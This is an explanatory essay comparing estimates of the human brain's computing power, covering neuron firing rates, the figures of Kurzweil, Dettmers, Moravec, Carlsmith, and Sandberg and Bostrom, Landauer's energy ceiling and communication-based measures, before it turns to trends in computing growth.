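AI Impacts explains how the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 how often cortical neurons spike, based on the cortex's energy use. Brain scans show how much glucose the cortex burns, and each molecule of glucose yields about 30 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. This works out to roughly 3 billion molecules of ATP per neuron per second. About 13% of that goes to spikes, and the rest goes to other work, such as maintaining the cell. A single spike uses more than 2 billion molecules, so the average cortical neuron has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per second, or one every six seconds. AI Impacts thinks the true average is unlikely to be much above one per second.

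Recordings from living people give higher firing rates. In *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,286 neurons in 29 epilepsy patients as they watched a film. The electrodes, which surgeons had implanted to locate the source of the patients' seizures, were mostly in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. The neurons fired 1.93 times per second on average. Nearly half of these "neurons" were signals that may combine several cells, which would raise the average.

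Electrodes also miss neurons that rarely fire. AI Impacts estimates that about 90% of neurons are silent in such experiments, so recorded averages are about ten times too high. Dividing 1.93 by ten gives about 0.2, close to the 0.16 from the energy budget. The match is encouraging because the two methods have little in common, but the tenfold correction is rough and the recordings come from one part of the brain in people with epilepsy.

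*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports average firing rates of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* says that the cells typically recorded in patients fire tens to hundreds of times per second, but puts the average for all neurons below one spike per second because of the energy cost. Neither source supports an average of 200 spikes per second.

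A low firing rate reduces a computer's work if the program calculates only when a spike arrives, but a program that updates every synapse a thousand times per second does the same arithmetic whether or not the neurons fire. Someone who thinks the voltage between spikes matters may need the second kind of program, in which case the number of updates per second replaces the firing rate in the formula.

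### What the ranges multiply to

| Factor | Low value | High value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 61 billion | 99 billion | 1.6 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Signals per second | 0.16 | 200 | 1,250 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ |

The low values multiply to about 10¹³ operations per second and the high values to 2 × 10²⁰, a difference of more than seven orders of magnitude. The four factors are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. But the range for operations per signal is only an illustration, taken from Kurzweil's work, and some models of the neuron require far more than a thousand operations per signal.

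The range for the firing rate can now be narrower. Lowering its high value from 200 signals per second to 2 reduces the highest estimate of the brain's computing power to 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The estimates still span five orders of magnitude, three of which come from uncertainty about the number of operations per signal. Better counts of neurons and synapses would therefore do little to narrow the estimate.

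### Kurzweil's estimates

Kurzweil's first well-known estimate, from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, is a simple version of this count. In a talk for the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil gave the same total, "20 million billion calculations per second", and a hundred trillion connections. That means 200 calculations per second for each connection:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 signals × 1 operation = 2 × 10¹⁶

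His number of connections is within a factor of two of the total from the direct counts, but his firing rate is a problem. With Lennie's rate of 0.16, the same calculation gives 1.6 × 10¹³, less than a thousandth of his estimate.

His 2005 figure of 10¹⁶, for reproducing what each brain region does, comes from a different method. His higher figure of 10¹⁹ counts parts again, this time with more happening at each synapse. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the factors:

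10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² transactions × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹

The thousand calculations are meant to cover the "salient nonlinearities", the ways in which a neuron's response is more than a weighted sum of its inputs. The appendix does not include Kurzweil's reasoning for choosing a thousand. The total is proportional to this number, so if the right number were ten, the estimate would be 10¹⁷.

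Kurzweil's 2024 book lowered the figure to 10¹⁴ operations per second, a hundredth of the figure he used for his 2005 forecast. The firing-rate evidence justifies a cut this large. A hundred trillion connections, each carrying one signal per second at one operation per signal, give exactly 10¹⁴. His estimates from 1999 to 2024 span five orders of magnitude, and the latest is the lowest. The reduction should bring forward the date when hardware matches the brain on his curve, but it doesn't make the software easier to write.

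### Dettmers's calculation

Dettmers includes the processing inside each neuron by extending the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model to cover events in the dendrites. In the original model, a neuron applies weights to its inputs, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and fires at random at the resulting rate. The extended model resembles a convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network common in image recognition. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the input to detect a pattern wherever it occurs.

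He needs a size for each neuron's filter in both space and time. For time, he notes that people take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably. That is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video at 30 frames per second, so he chooses five time steps.

He bases the filter's spatial dimensions on the number of dendrites and their branches. A granule cell has four dendrites with three branches each, which gives a filter of 3 × 4 × 5, or 60 weights. For a Purkinje cell, he uses 1,000 dendrites and a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000 weights. Each input also has five time steps, so a granule cell's 15 synapses supply 75 values and a Purkinje cell's 100,000 synapses supply 500,000.

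A full convolution applies every weight to every input value. The table reconstructs the calculation on that basis.

| | Granule cells | Purkinje cells |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 50 billion | 100 million |
| Weights in the filter | 60 | 50,000 |
| Input values | 75 | 500,000 |
| Multiplications per cell in one pass | 4,500 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Multiplications for all cells in one pass | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

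Each multiplication comes with an addition, which doubles the count to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per pass. At 200 passes per second, the total is 10²¹, within 10% of the 1.075 × 10²¹ that Dettmers gives for the whole brain. The rate of 200 is an assumption made for this reconstruction, but it lies within the range of 50 to 1,000 firings per second he gives for most neurons.

In this calculation, Purkinje cells do more than 99.9% of the brain's computing, although only about one neuron in 900 is a Purkinje cell. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much arithmetic this one unusual type of cell needs.

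The filter size affects the estimate most. Applying all 50,000 weights to each input value assumes that every synapse interacts with every branch of the cell. In real dendrites, an input mostly affects its own branch and the path from there to the cell body. If each input value needed only one weight, the total would fall by a factor of 50,000, to 2 × 10¹⁶, which happens to be Kurzweil's first estimate. The right number of weights per input value is probably between 1 and 50,000, but the anatomy alone does not show what it is.

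Dettmers could have used a method that requires less computation. He writes that brain simulations usually model the movement of charged particles with differential equations, and that a simple approximation called Euler's method solves them efficiently and accurately enough to reproduce real neurons' activity. He prefers convolution because a computer can train its weights, whereas it generally cannot learn from the differential equation models. That is a sensible reason for an AI researcher, but it makes his estimate depend on the computation his chosen method requires as well as on the biology.

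The timing is also inconsistent with 200 passes per second. Five steps at 30 frames per second last 167 milliseconds, and new input arrives only 30 times per second. One pass for each new frame would lower the total to 1.5 × 10²⁰. Storing the results for the previous four frames could avoid repeating most of that work, which might reduce the total by another factor of five. If 0.16 spikes per second is right for the cortex, Dettmers's range of 50 to 1,000 for most neurons is far too high, although some cells in the cerebellum fire tens of times per second.

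His synapse numbers are also inconsistent. He gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, but 100 million Purkinje cells with 100,000 each would account for all of them. Yet he says the cerebrum has a quarter of the neurons, each with 5,000 to 15,000 synapses, or 110 to 320 trillion in total. The error does not change his estimate of total computing power much, because the Purkinje cells dominate it, but it suggests that he did not check the inputs against one another.

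A more basic question is whether an AI needs to match the cerebellum at all. Dettmers says the cerebellum carries out almost all the brain's computation, though the cortex carries out almost all the important functions. He also argues that the cerebellum contributes to abstract thought and that changes in part of it can shift a young adult's non-verbal IQ by 10 to 15 points. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, describes it mainly as a store of scripts for movements such as signing one's name, and notes that people without a fully working cerebellum can still direct voluntary movements. If someone can reason well after losing much of the cerebellum, most of Dettmers's 10²¹ operations are unnecessary for human-level intelligence.

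Dettmers calls his result a lower bound because he leaves out several things that could raise the total. These are processing in the axon's endings, direct electrical connections between neurons, gene regulation and glia, the brain's other main type of cell. He also assigns no operations to learning because nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm. But the result is a lower bound only if he hasn't overestimated the parts he includes, and his filter size, firing rate and weight for the cerebellum could each have led him to do so. It is better to treat 10²¹ as the computing power that one rather demanding model would need.

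### How much detail inside a neuron matters

There is good evidence for processing inside neurons, whatever the flaws in Dettmers's arithmetic. Dendrites, the branches that carry inputs to the cell body, can produce their own electrical surges, called dendritic spikes, when enough inputs arrive close together. A spike may make the whole neuron fire, or it may open channels in neighbouring branches so that they respond more strongly to the next input. Dettmers compares this to max-pooling, a step in image-recognition networks that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. A single neuron could then detect combinations of inputs that a simple weighted sum would miss.

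David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much this adds in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They fed random patterns of spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately.

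They next removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors. These channels open only when a neurotransmitter binds to them and the local voltage is already raised, which makes a dendrite's response strongly nonlinear. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer could predict the neuron's firing. This is persuasive evidence that the extra layers were modelling events in the dendrites.

The result shows that one kind of network, trained in one way, needed that many layers, not that a neuron does as much computing as a deep network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable parameters instead of millions. The model's design is closer to that of a neuron, with branches that combine inputs, and internal variables that fade at different speeds.

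A network with ten million parameters that makes a prediction every millisecond needs roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so one for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, twice Dettmers's figure. With 8,000 parameters per neuron, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, although both networks reproduce the same cell. Even the lower figure is probably too high for the whole brain, because it treats every granule cell as if it were a large cortical neuron.

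Neither experiment tested whether the brain uses all this complexity. The inputs were random, and the networks had to copy the cell's exact spike times. If thinking depends only on approximate firing rates across many neurons, a much cruder copy would be enough.

One argument for including dendrites in the estimate is based on energy use. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) points out that adding two numbers on modern hardware may take 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much. Brains also use a lot of energy to move signals. The paper proposes that adding active dendrites to artificial networks can reduce the energy needed for communication. By the same reasoning, evolution may have favoured neurons that process inputs locally before sending signals on. If so, replacing these neurons with simple units would require more units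 and more connections, and ignoring dendrites would make the estimate of the brain's computing power too low.

### Simulating the brain at different levels

This question is central to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which estimates the computing power needed at several levels of detail instead of choosing one model of the neuron. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, reports the estimates for the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought most plausible, and adds what each would have cost to run at 2015 prices.

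| Level of detail | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When neurons fire and how strongly they connect | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in each neuron's parts | 10²² | $1 billion |
| Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of chemicals in the cell | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion |

The full list spans an even wider range, from 10¹⁵ for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of individual molecules. Even the three plausible levels differ by a factor of ten million. Most of the gap comes from how many quantities the computer has to track and how often it updates them. For example, updating 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond takes 10¹⁸ updates per second, which already equals the figure for the spiking network.

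Slow processes do not necessarily add much to the computation needed to simulate a brain. Dettmers counts gene regulation among the things that make his estimate too low, but he also says it responds to demands lasting minutes to hours. A quantity that changes once a minute needs 60,000 times fewer updates than one that changes every millisecond. Simulating chemistry takes a lot of computation when the simulation has to follow a vast number of molecules or track fast reactions in each small part of a cell. It is unknown whether intelligence depends on either of these details.

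These figures are also for emulation, in which the copy has to behave like the original brain. An AI only has to do the same kinds of tasks, which can take far less computation. For example, simulating the voltages in a pocket calculator's circuits takes far more arithmetic than doing the sum itself. If a neuron's chemistry is only the brain's way of implementing something simpler, the higher levels in the table greatly overstate what an AI needs.

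Large simulations show that the middle level's estimate is at least the right order of magnitude for its purpose. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and researchers in Japan announced a detailed simulation of a mouse's entire cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on the supercomputer Fugaku, which can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The simulation ran more slowly than a real brain, so matching a brain's speed would take more, which is consistent with Sandberg and Bostrom's 10²² FLOP/s. The scaling is crude because human and mouse neurons differ in size and software rarely uses a supercomputer's full speed.

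Dettmers doubts that such projects can show how much computing power intelligence requires. A simulation starts from random signals and settles into patterns of activity, which researchers compare with recordings from real brains. A good match supports the rules they built into the simulation, but it does not show what the activity means or whether it could do anything useful. The simulated brain also has no memories, because nobody has trained its connections. Dettmers proposes a more demanding test, which is whether a simulation of the visual system can perform well on standard image-recognition tasks. If it did, researchers could remove one biological detail at a time to see when the simulation stops recognising objects.

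## Estimating it from what the brain does and from physical limits

Anyone who counts the brain's parts to estimate its computing power has to decide how much of what happens inside a neuron matters, and nobody knows. Moravec avoided this problem by picking a part of the brain that does a job computers can also do, working out how much computing the job takes, and scaling the result up to the whole brain.

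### Scaling up from the retina

The piece he picked was the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, but only a million of them, the ganglion cells, send signals on to the rest of the brain, each through its own fibre of the optic nerve. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting on one patch of the image, where it signals an edge or a movement. Robot-vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one of these, and he judged that the retina processes about ten images a second:

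10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS in the units of his 1998 paper. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, traces the argument to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and lists the same two totals for the book's version.

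If a ganglion cell's dendrites do complex processing, the effects appear in the signals the retina sends, and a program only has to produce equally useful results. Moravec made clear that 10¹⁴ instructions per second would not be enough to simulate the brain's neurons. That allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few. He meant the figure for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

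Moravec's figure of 10⁹ for the retina is incomplete because it covers only the functions for which he had programs, detecting edges and movements. The retina can also anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected flash has failed to arrive, and adapt to light levels that vary by nine orders of magnitude over a day.

The factor of 100,000 is also doubtful. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, gives the retina an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which implies a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain would then be only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, which would cut Moravec's total to 4 × 10¹².

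Carlsmith tried several other bases for scaling. The last column of the table starts from two newer and much higher estimates for the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's 10⁹ | Whole brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
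| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and brain differ in structure, and he preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Synapse counts partly support Moravec. If the retina has a billion synapses, as Sarpeshkar says, it has about ten per neuron, while the brain as a whole has a thousand or more per neuron. A typical brain neuron would then combine far more inputs, so it is reasonable to assume that it does more computing. However, Carlsmith does not know where the figure of a billion comes from.

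The retina could still be a poor sample of the brain. It changes less with experience than the cortex does, and its signals run mostly in one direction, whereas the cortex has a lot of feedback. The difference in learning is more worrying, because a program that only detects edges doesn't need to learn. Moravec argued the other way, that strong evolutionary pressure to perfect vision may have given the retina more computing power for its size than average brain tissue. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

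Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But the check adds very little, because nobody has measured that efficiency. If it were one in 3,000, the same match would imply that the brain runs at about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

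### Copying the retina's signals

The newer estimates in the table come from artificial neural networks that predict when ganglion cells will fire. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one on salamander cells in 2019. It needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one second of output from a single cell, but most of this computation is in the early layers, which many cells can share. The network needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell for the five to fifteen cells of a typical experiment, and would need about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell for 2,500 cells. Carlsmith used the lower figure, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells, but acknowledged that he had no firm basis for choosing the number of cells. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, trained on primate cells, gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

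These figures are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's estimate for the same tissue. Part of the increase may reflect functions that he left out, but much of it probably comes from copying the cells' exact signals. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, can sort colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 categories. At ten pictures a second, it uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network uses to predict the cells' response to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. Recognising objects goes well beyond anything a retina does, so if it takes less computing than predicting the retina's spikes, the prediction must use more computing than the retina's job requires.

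### Modelling cells and comparing abilities

Carlsmith compared several approaches, including Moravec's, after consulting more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, though a better design might need fewer.

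He put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which is to model the signals that cells send one another and ignore processes inside a cell that don't affect those signals. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. One simple operation per neuron every ten milliseconds takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷.

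Carlsmith thinks the same range also covers learning. For example, the method engineers use to train artificial networks only about doubles the computing needed to run one. He also expects glia and slower chemical signals to add little, mainly because his impression is that computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary to ordinary signals between neurons. His own brief look at their speed, precision and prevalence seemed compatible with that view. Energy use also suggests that glia add little, since by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

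Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could be too low or too high. It is too low if a program has to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a spike arrives. But counting parts can also greatly overestimate computing power, as Carlsmith shows with a graphics chip, the Nvidia V100. It has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, when it does about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because a single FLOP takes many transistors, and the brain may likewise need many neurons for one useful step.

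A complete simulation of a simple animal would show which details matter, but nobody had one when Carlsmith wrote. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even so, no simulated worm at the time behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

Carlsmith's functional method generalises Moravec's. He applied it to the visual cortex as well as the retina, using the neural network EfficientNet-B2 as the comparison for the cortex. In his middle case, he assumes that recognition as good as a person's takes 10¹² FLOP/s, 100 times as much computing as the network uses, and that the visual cortex devotes 1% of its capacity to the task. The visual cortex has roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. More extreme guesses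 give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

He calls these inputs "very made-up". The percentage is the worst one, because the visual cortex also predicts, learns and responds to the animal's own movements, often with the same neurons. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a cautious estimate, such as a millionth, may be meaningless. The choice of task also matters, because a network that also locates the objects in a picture takes about 300 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2.

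The AI researcher Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in 2019. He assumed that speech recognition uses at least 0.1% of the brain. Because one system could do it with 10⁹ FLOP/s, this implies at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. A comparison based on translation gave 10¹³ FLOP/s. These estimates are low and depend just as heavily on a guessed percentage.

### The energy limit

Physics offers a ceiling that requires much less knowledge of neurons. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy as heat:

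E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. A computer erases information whenever it takes a step whose inputs can't be recovered from the result alone. Adding 2 and 3 to get 5 is such a step, because 5 could also have come from 1 and 4. Erasing information leaves the computer with fewer possible states, which lowers its entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the computer must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much.

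The brain runs at about 310 kelvins, where the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. It uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do about 10²¹ such operations a second. If it used the most efficient digital multipliers that Carlsmith found, which erase 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, it could do about 10¹⁹ multiplications a second.

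Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ is thus close to the most that 20 watts could support if the brain worked like an ideal 8-bit computer. Real neurons use far more energy than that ideal. A single cortical spike releases nearly 100 billion times the minimum energy for one bit, and a 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues found that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum for each bit they register. If every useful operation in the brain used 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum, 20 watts would support between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. This calculation is rough because it treats one operation as one bit, but the range is close to the one Carlsmith got by modelling cells.

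But Landauer's principle limits only erasures, and a system can compute without erasing anything. Multiplication, for example, is reversible if the computer keeps one of the inputs along with the product. Splitting a product of two primes back into its factors need not erase anything either, because only one pair of primes gives that product. Yet it can take a great deal of computing. Factoring one number of about 800 bits took roughly 900 years of processor time. If the brain had evolved reversible operations, the computing needed to match it could in principle exceed the ceiling derived from Landauer's principle.

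The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both told Carlsmith they expected the brain to erase at least about one bit for each operation that matters. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible. Carlsmith sides with the majority and thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than the ceiling allows, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The principle only limits what irreversible computers can do, so the evidence that neurons waste energy, which is about brains themselves, is more convincing.

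### Measuring communication

A large computer can spend much of its time waiting for data to arrive. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, therefore measured how fast the brain moves information around instead of how much arithmetic it does. The unit is traversed edges per second, or TEPS, which comes from a test for supercomputers. The computer builds a graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and searches through it while the test counts how many edges it follows each second. In the brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the edges, and a spike that crosses a synapse follows one edge:

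(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The supercomputer Sequoia held the 2015 record of 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain's performance was between one and about thirty times Sequoia's. At that year's prices, the brain's performance would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Grace guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring it to $100 an hour, a well-paid person's wage, between 2022 and 2029.

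This estimate multiplies the same two quantities as the synapse counts, so it is not an independent check on them. It adds a comparison with how well computers communicate. AI Impacts then converted the result from TEPS to FLOP/s. According to Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), eight top supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, and a brain with the same ratio would do 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

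The conversion is the weak part because the ratio reflects how engineers balance communication and arithmetic in supercomputers, which they build largely for arithmetic. Nothing suggests that the brain evolved the same balance. Sharma cites an estimate that about 95% of the energy neurons use goes to communication. If that is right, the brain probably does less arithmetic per signal than a supercomputer, and the converted figure is too high. The computer scientist Paul Christiano instead compared the brain's communication with that of a V100 GPU and thought the brain's looked similar or slightly worse, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith reports both results but did not vet either.

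### How far the methods agree

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Those two figures are six orders of magnitude, or twenty doublings, apart, and his probabilities are consistent with a 40% chance that the requirement falls between them. If computing power doubles every two years, going from the lower figure to the higher one would take forty years.

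Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates, though some, including the neuroscientists Erik De Schutter and Konrad Kording, were more open to high ones. He also notes that most published estimates multiply the number of synapses by firing rates and differ mainly in the numbers they put in. Their agreement is therefore only limited reassurance, because if that approach is mistaken, none of them is a good guide.

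In his 2026 calculation, Sharma used a central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain's computing power, which he took from earlier reviews. He thinks the published figures differ because people disagree about which events in the brain count as operations. He uses the number as a benchmark and does not claim that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

### Simulating a brain or matching it

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Carlsmith argues that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has no single meaning, just as no number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge.

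Simulating a brain in more detail takes more computing power. Henry Markram, who has led large brain-simulation projects, estimated that simulating a human brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. This is far above the energy ceiling because the computer would be tracking countless events that the brain doesn't use to compute. The computing power needed is hard to estimate even for moderate levels of detail. Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons seems inconsistent with the method they use elsewhere, which gives 10¹⁹.

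The best possible program for matching the brain's performance might need very little computing. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers mentally occupies a great many neurons, while a computer can do it in one FLOP. Nobody knows how far this inefficiency extends to vision or planning, which evolution had much more reason to make efficient. Christiano expects that at least some tasks use most of the brain and that the brain performs them almost as efficiently as possible. If so, no program could match the brain at everything with much less computing than the brain uses.

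A singularity forecast needs an estimate of the computing power required by programs that people can actually find, because human-level AI arrives when someone runs such a program. A forecast based on the minimum that any possible program would need will tend to be too early, since people may not have discovered that program. Using the computing power needed for a detailed brain simulation instead will make the forecast too late if engineers first find a program that needs less. If brain scanning and neuroscience become good enough to make such a simulation possible, the computing power it needs sets an upper limit. Until then there is no upper limit, because people may have no suitable program to run, however fast their computers are.

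The computing needed by programs that engineers can find also changes as methods improve, although the usual calculation treats the brain estimate as fixed. We cannot predict from neurons what engineers will discover. The most relevant estimates start from working programs, as Moravec did with robot vision and Carlsmith with image recognition. They give roughly 10¹² to 3 × 10¹⁷, depending on the scaling. But they extrapolate from abilities computers already had to ones they lacked, and they cover only the computing needed to run a program. Finding one by training takes far more, which is why Cotra used Carlsmith's work as an input to a separate calculation.

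The table lists these estimates and the earlier ones based on counting parts. The figures are in operations per second unless the table gives another unit.

| Method | Source | Estimate | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vision compared with the retina | Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Matching, with very efficient programs |
| Speech recognition and translation | Drexler | 10¹² to 10¹³ | Matching, with programs already found |
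| Image recognition compared with the visual cortex | Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Matching, with programs already found |
| Function of each brain region | Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ (10¹⁴ in his 2024 book) | Matching |
| Signals between cells | Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Matching, by modelling only the signals that matter |
| All four methods together | Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ probably enough; under 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ | Matching, given the right software |
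| Networks that predict ganglion cells' spikes | Carlsmith | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | Simulating cells' output |
| Synapses × signals | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Simulating, with very simple neurons |
| Synapses × signals, with nonlinear neurons | Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁹ | Simulating |
| Neurons as convolutional networks | Dettmers | 10²¹ | Simulating, with neurons a computer can train |
| Brain emulation at three levels of detail | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ | Simulating |
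| Landauer's principle | Carlsmith | 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures; 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP/s | Ceiling, if the brain's operations resemble FLOPs |
| Spikes as traversed edges | Grace | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | Matching the brain's communication |
| Traversed edges converted to arithmetic | AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Arithmetic of a supercomputer that communicates as fast as a brain |
| Communication compared with a V100 | Christiano | 10¹⁴ or less | Arithmetic of a chip that communicates as fast as a brain |
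| Central value from earlier reviews | Sharma | 10¹⁶, within a factor of ten or more | Yardstick for comparing computers with brains |

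## Which growth rate of computing a forecast uses

The growth rate of computing depends on what a forecaster measures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the computing used to train the largest language models and 1.7 years for the computing that a dollar buys. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies computing by about ten million and the second by fifty or sixty.

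### What each measure counts

The number of transistors (tiny switches) on each chip has kept doubling every two years, as Moore's law predicts, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk on what the end of Moore's law would mean for AI. But the rate at which chips step through their work has been flat since 2004, so extra transistors add speed only by letting a chip do more things at once. Moore's original observation also included price, and by that measure the law failed in 2011, when the cost per transistor stopped falling. That cost has since risen to roughly its 2005 level.

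The speed of a single AI chip grows a little more slowly than the transistor count. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed at arithmetic on 16-bit numbers grew 36% a year.

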